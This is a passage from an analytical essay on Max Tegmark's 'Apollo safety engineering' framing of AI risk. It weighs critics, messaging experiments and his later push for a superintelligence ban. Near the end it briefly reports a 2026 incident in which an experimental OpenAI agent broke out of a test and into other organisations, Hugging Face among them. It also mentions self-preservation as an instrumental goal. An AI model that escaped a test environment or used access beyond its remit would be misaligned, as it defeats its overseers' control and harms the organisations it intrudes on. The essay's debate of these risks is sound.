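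Markets and regulators may fill part of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads its rivals, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They are less worried about races between countries, since a government that neglects safety will mostly hurt its own people, as with nuclear power. That holds for accidents that stay within a country's borders, but the accident in premise 4 would cross them.

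Stopping the companies also raises a problem of consent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), according to Downes's summary, they object to interventions that respond to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. But a person who reasonably fears superintelligence could object that its builders never asked permission either. The Apollo comparison offers little guidance on this problem, because NASA could ask its astronauts for their consent.

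### Harder than rocketry

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that comparing AI to spaceflight makes AI look too easy. Even in rocketry, good engineers with good theories often fail. Yudkowsky describes the $813 million Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had tested its hardware on Earth, but no test had reproduced the conditions of an eleven-month flight.

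His other example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed so that engineers could correct its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Plans to fix AI after its release have the same weakness if a fault impairs people's ability to fix the AI.

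Yudkowsky thinks engineers couldn't begin to apply NASA's methods to superintelligence. NASA's engineers start with a design that should work for reasons they understand, then look for what could make it fail. He compares asking for a safe superintelligence to asking an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that makes people immortal. The engineer would refuse, because nobody knows what a working version would look like. Apollo's part-by-part failure analysis also depended on understanding the design, and researchers can't yet divide a neural network into parts whose possible failures they know.

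Engineers can still analyse the larger system around an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses a language model to write a fraudulent email. The model can't distinguish the request from ordinary marketing, so an engineer who studied only the model would miss the danger. One who studied the whole attack could add email filters, browser warnings and staff training. This is safety engineering, and it doesn't require a theory of how the model works. It helps much less against a system that can outwit the people running the filters.

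If Yudkowsky is right, a proper safety analysis of superintelligence would end with a recommendation not to build it. That would still be safety engineering, as it was when Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger. The recommendation could be temporary, since early estimates of Apollo's chances were terrible and NASA kept working on the spacecraft until it was fit to fly. The 2025 statement reported by The World calls for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that developers can build it safely. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely to agree about AI risks. If they are right, the ban could last indefinitely.

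## How the framing works as communication

Premise 1 treats safety engineering and scaremongering as opposites, but safety engineering is an activity, and whether someone is scaremongering depends on whether the evidence supports their claim about how dangerous something is. A person can do safety engineering properly and still get that claim wrong.

When Tegmark answers critics by saying that he is doing safety engineering, he doesn't show whether his estimate of the danger is sound. At NASA, the analysts who put the chance of a safe Moon landing and return below 5% were doing safety engineering, but their figure turned out far too gloomy. The Thiokol engineers who were worried about Challenger's seals gave a frightening warning that proved correct.

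### Imagining a disaster

Mathias Sundin, a Swedish commentator on AI, objects in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* that a disaster isn't going to happen just because people can imagine it. The availability heuristic strengthens this objection. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. A speaker who describes disasters vividly may therefore raise an audience's estimate of the risk without offering any evidence. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes a humanities scholar who made a related point about Tegmark's book, saying that its "wonderful stories" make the subject easy to talk about but don't mean that the greatest risk lies there.

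The reply to Sundin's objection is that engineers have to list a failure before they can find out how likely it is. NASA's Safety Office worried that lunar dust might catch fire in the cabin. It never did, but the office was still right to raise the possibility, because a fire could have killed the crew. The objection does hold against people who treat the list as a forecast.

Tegmark has sometimes made forecasts too. On the Swedish radio show *Sommar* in August 2023, he said he believed that AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin called this a promise of certain doom. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, replies that "probably" doesn't mean "certainly". He adds that less than half a minute later, Tegmark asked what people could do to change direction. Later in the show, Tegmark compared humanity to a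 child cycling over a precipice despite repeated warnings.

Haggstrom is right that Sundin misrepresented Tegmark. Tegmark's forecast depends on people not changing course, just as the Thiokol engineers' warning depended on NASA launching in the cold. But "probably" in that forecast still means more likely than not, which is a much stronger claim than the one in *Life 3.0*, where the danger only had to be non-negligible. The stronger claim needs evidence about AI, which the Apollo comparison doesn't provide.

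### What the comparison does for a speaker

Tegmark thinks dystopian films leave people "paralyzed with fear" about AI, so he tries to discuss it more hopefully. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, he told a Boston audience that his book is "not called 'Doom and Gloom 3.0'", and he brought up Apollo 11 to start on an optimistic note. He also described asking students where they want to be in ten years. A student who could only answer that she might get murdered or get cancer would be planning her career badly, he said, yet people think about AI this way because every film about it is a new dystopia.

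Tegmark can use Apollo to talk about danger without that effect, because the audience already knows that the astronauts came home and the story gives worried people something to do. The comparison also gives him some of the authority of engineers, which he reinforced in Boston by saying that "we over at MIT" call this kind of analysis safety engineering.

The happy ending comes from his choice of example, though. A speaker who used Challenger instead would describe the same agency and many of the same methods, but would leave the audience much less confident that planning ahead is enough.

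Comparisons can also affect which policies seem natural. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that people have compared AI to fire, climate change, nuclear fission and first contact with aliens, while the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons brings arms control to mind, even though AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Comparing it to the Apollo programme brings to mind a capable organisation that wants its project to succeed and manages it carefully. This picture flatters AI developers, which probably helped when Tegmark was trying to win them over.

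### Doubts about the messengers

Leonardo Impett, a digital humanities scholar who reviewed *Life 3.0* for New Left Review, doubts that the AI safety movement has much to do with engineering. He describes a circle of science popularisers and wealthy industrialists that also includes AI researchers, but says it would be a mistake to think that it "emerged organically among concerned engineers". He complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about machine-learning systems.

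We can't judge whether a worry is justified by where it began. But people who don't work closely with a machine may look for the wrong failures. NASA had this problem before the Apollo 1 fire, when its safety staff lost touch with the engineers.

Impett's criticism is also dated. By the summer of 2026, over 1,100 scientists and senior employees at top AI firms had asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview with Tegmark. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their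 final goals. Many experts seem to share the concern without knowing the theory that AI safety researchers use to explain it.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the harsher charge that AGI's builders use the language of safety to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics.

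A bad motive doesn't make a warning false. Price expects anyone who raises an alarm to face attacks on their character, and says good institutions ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The charge of bad motives also fits Tegmark less well now that he wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence.

Gebru and Torres's better argument is that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI. This weakens the Apollo comparison, because NASA knew what its spacecraft was supposed to do. But their conclusion is close to Tegmark's current one. They want researchers to work on defined tasks, and Tegmark told The World that most people want controllable tools, such as AI for curing cancer, and not a new species.

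### The cost of sounding normal

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, on Slate Star Codex, describes a different way of making AI risk respectable. The 2019 book, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, begins with problems people already know from the news, such as deepfakes and biased algorithms, and then presents superintelligence as a larger version of them. Alexander admires the result, joking that Russell could report an alien landing on the White House lawn and people would agree it was interesting, then turn to the sports page.

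The joke suggests that a calm account may not move anyone to act. Alexander worries mainly about credibility. He thinks the media exaggerated several of the present-day dangers that Russell relied on, and he fears that if people who warn about AI "fall for every panic", nobody will believe them when it matters. He partly withdraws this worry because he doubts that society punishes people for being wrong, but he remains uneasy. He argues that an extreme claim about the far future can be easier to defend than a weak claim about the present that the evidence contradicts.

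Tegmark draws on history much as Russell draws on the news, and he runs a similar risk. Listeners can't check what a superintelligence would do, but they can easily look up the Apollo program and learn that a fire killed three astronauts. If they see that safety engineering didn't "guarantee" anything, they may trust the rest of the talk less.

Zack M. Davis, who commented on the review, gives another reason for accuracy. He thinks speakers should present the arguments that actually convinced them, so that listeners can weigh those arguments against everything else they know. Tegmark's case for danger rests on how more intelligent species have treated less intelligent ones. The Apollo comparison may get people to listen, but they need the argument about species to judge whether he is right.

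### What experiments have found

No published experiment seems to have tested the Apollo comparison. The closest evidence comes from studies of other messages about AI and from older research on fear.

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asked for discussion of "actual risks". Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

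The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A ten-point version of the question gave weaker evidence of this effect. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

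This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out other worries in readers' minds. It can't show whether governments, which have limited time and money, get distracted.

Research on fear in general is fairly encouraging for people who issue warnings. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) summarises an analysis of 248 samples, covering over 27,000 people, by Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues. They found that frightening messages usually work, and Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which they backfire. That claim was too strong, since *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper about vaccination messages, cites an experiment in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

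Changing what people think is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

An earlier analysis, which *Misinformation lingers in memory* also cites, found that fear can change behaviour, at least when people believe they can avert the threat. This supports Tegmark's decision to connect the worry with a task. But the task in the Apollo story is one for engineers. The story might encourage an AI researcher to work on safety, but most of a TED audience would need something else to do, such as asking politicians for regulation.

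In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which message in each set would make them most and least likely to do something like sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. A message's theme mattered more than its presentation, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a better framing will get the public to act on extinction.

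Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive. Their test doesn't establish this, because people only ranked messages against one another, and the lowest-ranked message may still have some effect. The researchers also work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which want to know what motivates people, and the most motivating message isn't necessarily the most accurate.

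*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers another sign that wording matters less than content. Of the 815 participants, 718 read about AI in language that either did or didn't make it sound human, and the choice of language had no substantial effect on their views. The other 97 read articles about the dangers of AI and did change their minds. Calling a warning "safety engineering" may therefore achieve little by itself, although a historical comparison changes more than a few words.

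A real incident may persuade people better than any comparison. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent hacked out of a test and into several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from before and after the full story came out. In July, the researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers told new groups about the Hugging Face incident instead, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

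Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the Hugging Face incident may not explain the whole result. But the result makes sense, because sceptics were asking for evidence that AI can do something its developers didn't intend. The incident provides that evidence, while Apollo shows that planning can work.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk by Soares about the case that superintelligence would cause extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median overstates the change, because respondents chose from broad bands and 61% chose the same one both times. The mean rose by only six points. The audience had chosen to come,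 there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the study.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have been easier to scare. These experiments can't settle the charge of scaremongering, because they measure how much people's views change, not whether the new views are more accurate.

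### From research grants to a ban

In December 2017, Tegmark opposed slowing AI down and was asking for money for safety research. His institute had given around 37 grants with Musk's help, and he said government agencies were providing almost no funding. The Apollo comparison suited this request because NASA did its safety work so that the rocket could fly.

In March 2023 Tegmark organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, according to The Guardian (2023), but the companies didn't pause. He said he hadn't expected the letter to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom".

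That spring, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. He complained that people were responding with denial, mockery and resignation. This comparison is very different from the one with a Moon rocket, since nobody builds an asteroid or hopes to benefit from it.

The article also claimed that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Survey results vary. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median estimate among 1,321 researchers was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Calling the article safety engineering wouldn't help a reader decide which figure to believe.

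Tegmark still presented a pause as part of ordinary safety practice that September. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he pointed to the strict rules for research on dangerous viruses. He argued that if AI had similar standards, some work would have to pause until companies could meet them.

By October 2025, Tegmark supported a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that developers can build it safely. In the Democracy Now! interview, he added that nobody should be allowed to do recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

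A ban can still be safety engineering, just as Thiokol's recommendation to delay the Challenger launch was. Price recounts that a NASA manager responded by asking, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The engineers only wanted to wait for warmer weather and weren't against spaceflight. The 2025 statement also has a condition for lifting its ban, though a much vaguer one than a temperature. A permanent ban would be harder to describe as a delay.

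Some of Tegmark's reasons for holding back AI have little to do with making it safe first. He told The World that society had rejected human cloning because people found it disgusting and feared losing control over their species. He also said he didn't want his two-year-old son to become economically obsolete, even if humanity survived. Better engineering wouldn't answer these objections, because they are about what kind of future AI should lead to. They may be good reasons for a ban, but the reply that "this is safety engineering" doesn't cover them.

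A ban also needs stronger evidence than a research grant, because it could mean giving up much more. On *Sommar*, Tegmark said that superintelligence under human control would quickly cure all diseases and lift everyone out of poverty. He now argues that people can get many of the benefits from less powerful tools. If he is wrong about that, the case for a ban depends more heavily on how likely the catastrophe is.

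Tegmark may have stopped using the Apollo line, though a few interviews can't prove that he has dropped it for good. He doesn't use it in the interviews with The World or Democracy Now!, and it doesn't appear in the summary of his October 2026 conversation with the physicist Brian Keating in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). In that conversation, he describes superintelligence as a new species that might treat people as people treat ants.

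More recently, Tegmark has used a sandwich shop to explain regulation. He told Democracy Now! that a health inspector who found 18 rats in his kitchen could stop him from selling sandwiches, but couldn't stop him from releasing superintelligent robots he didn't know how to control. The joke fits his current demands better than Apollo does, because NASA was checking its own work and Tegmark now wants an outside regulator that can stop a company.
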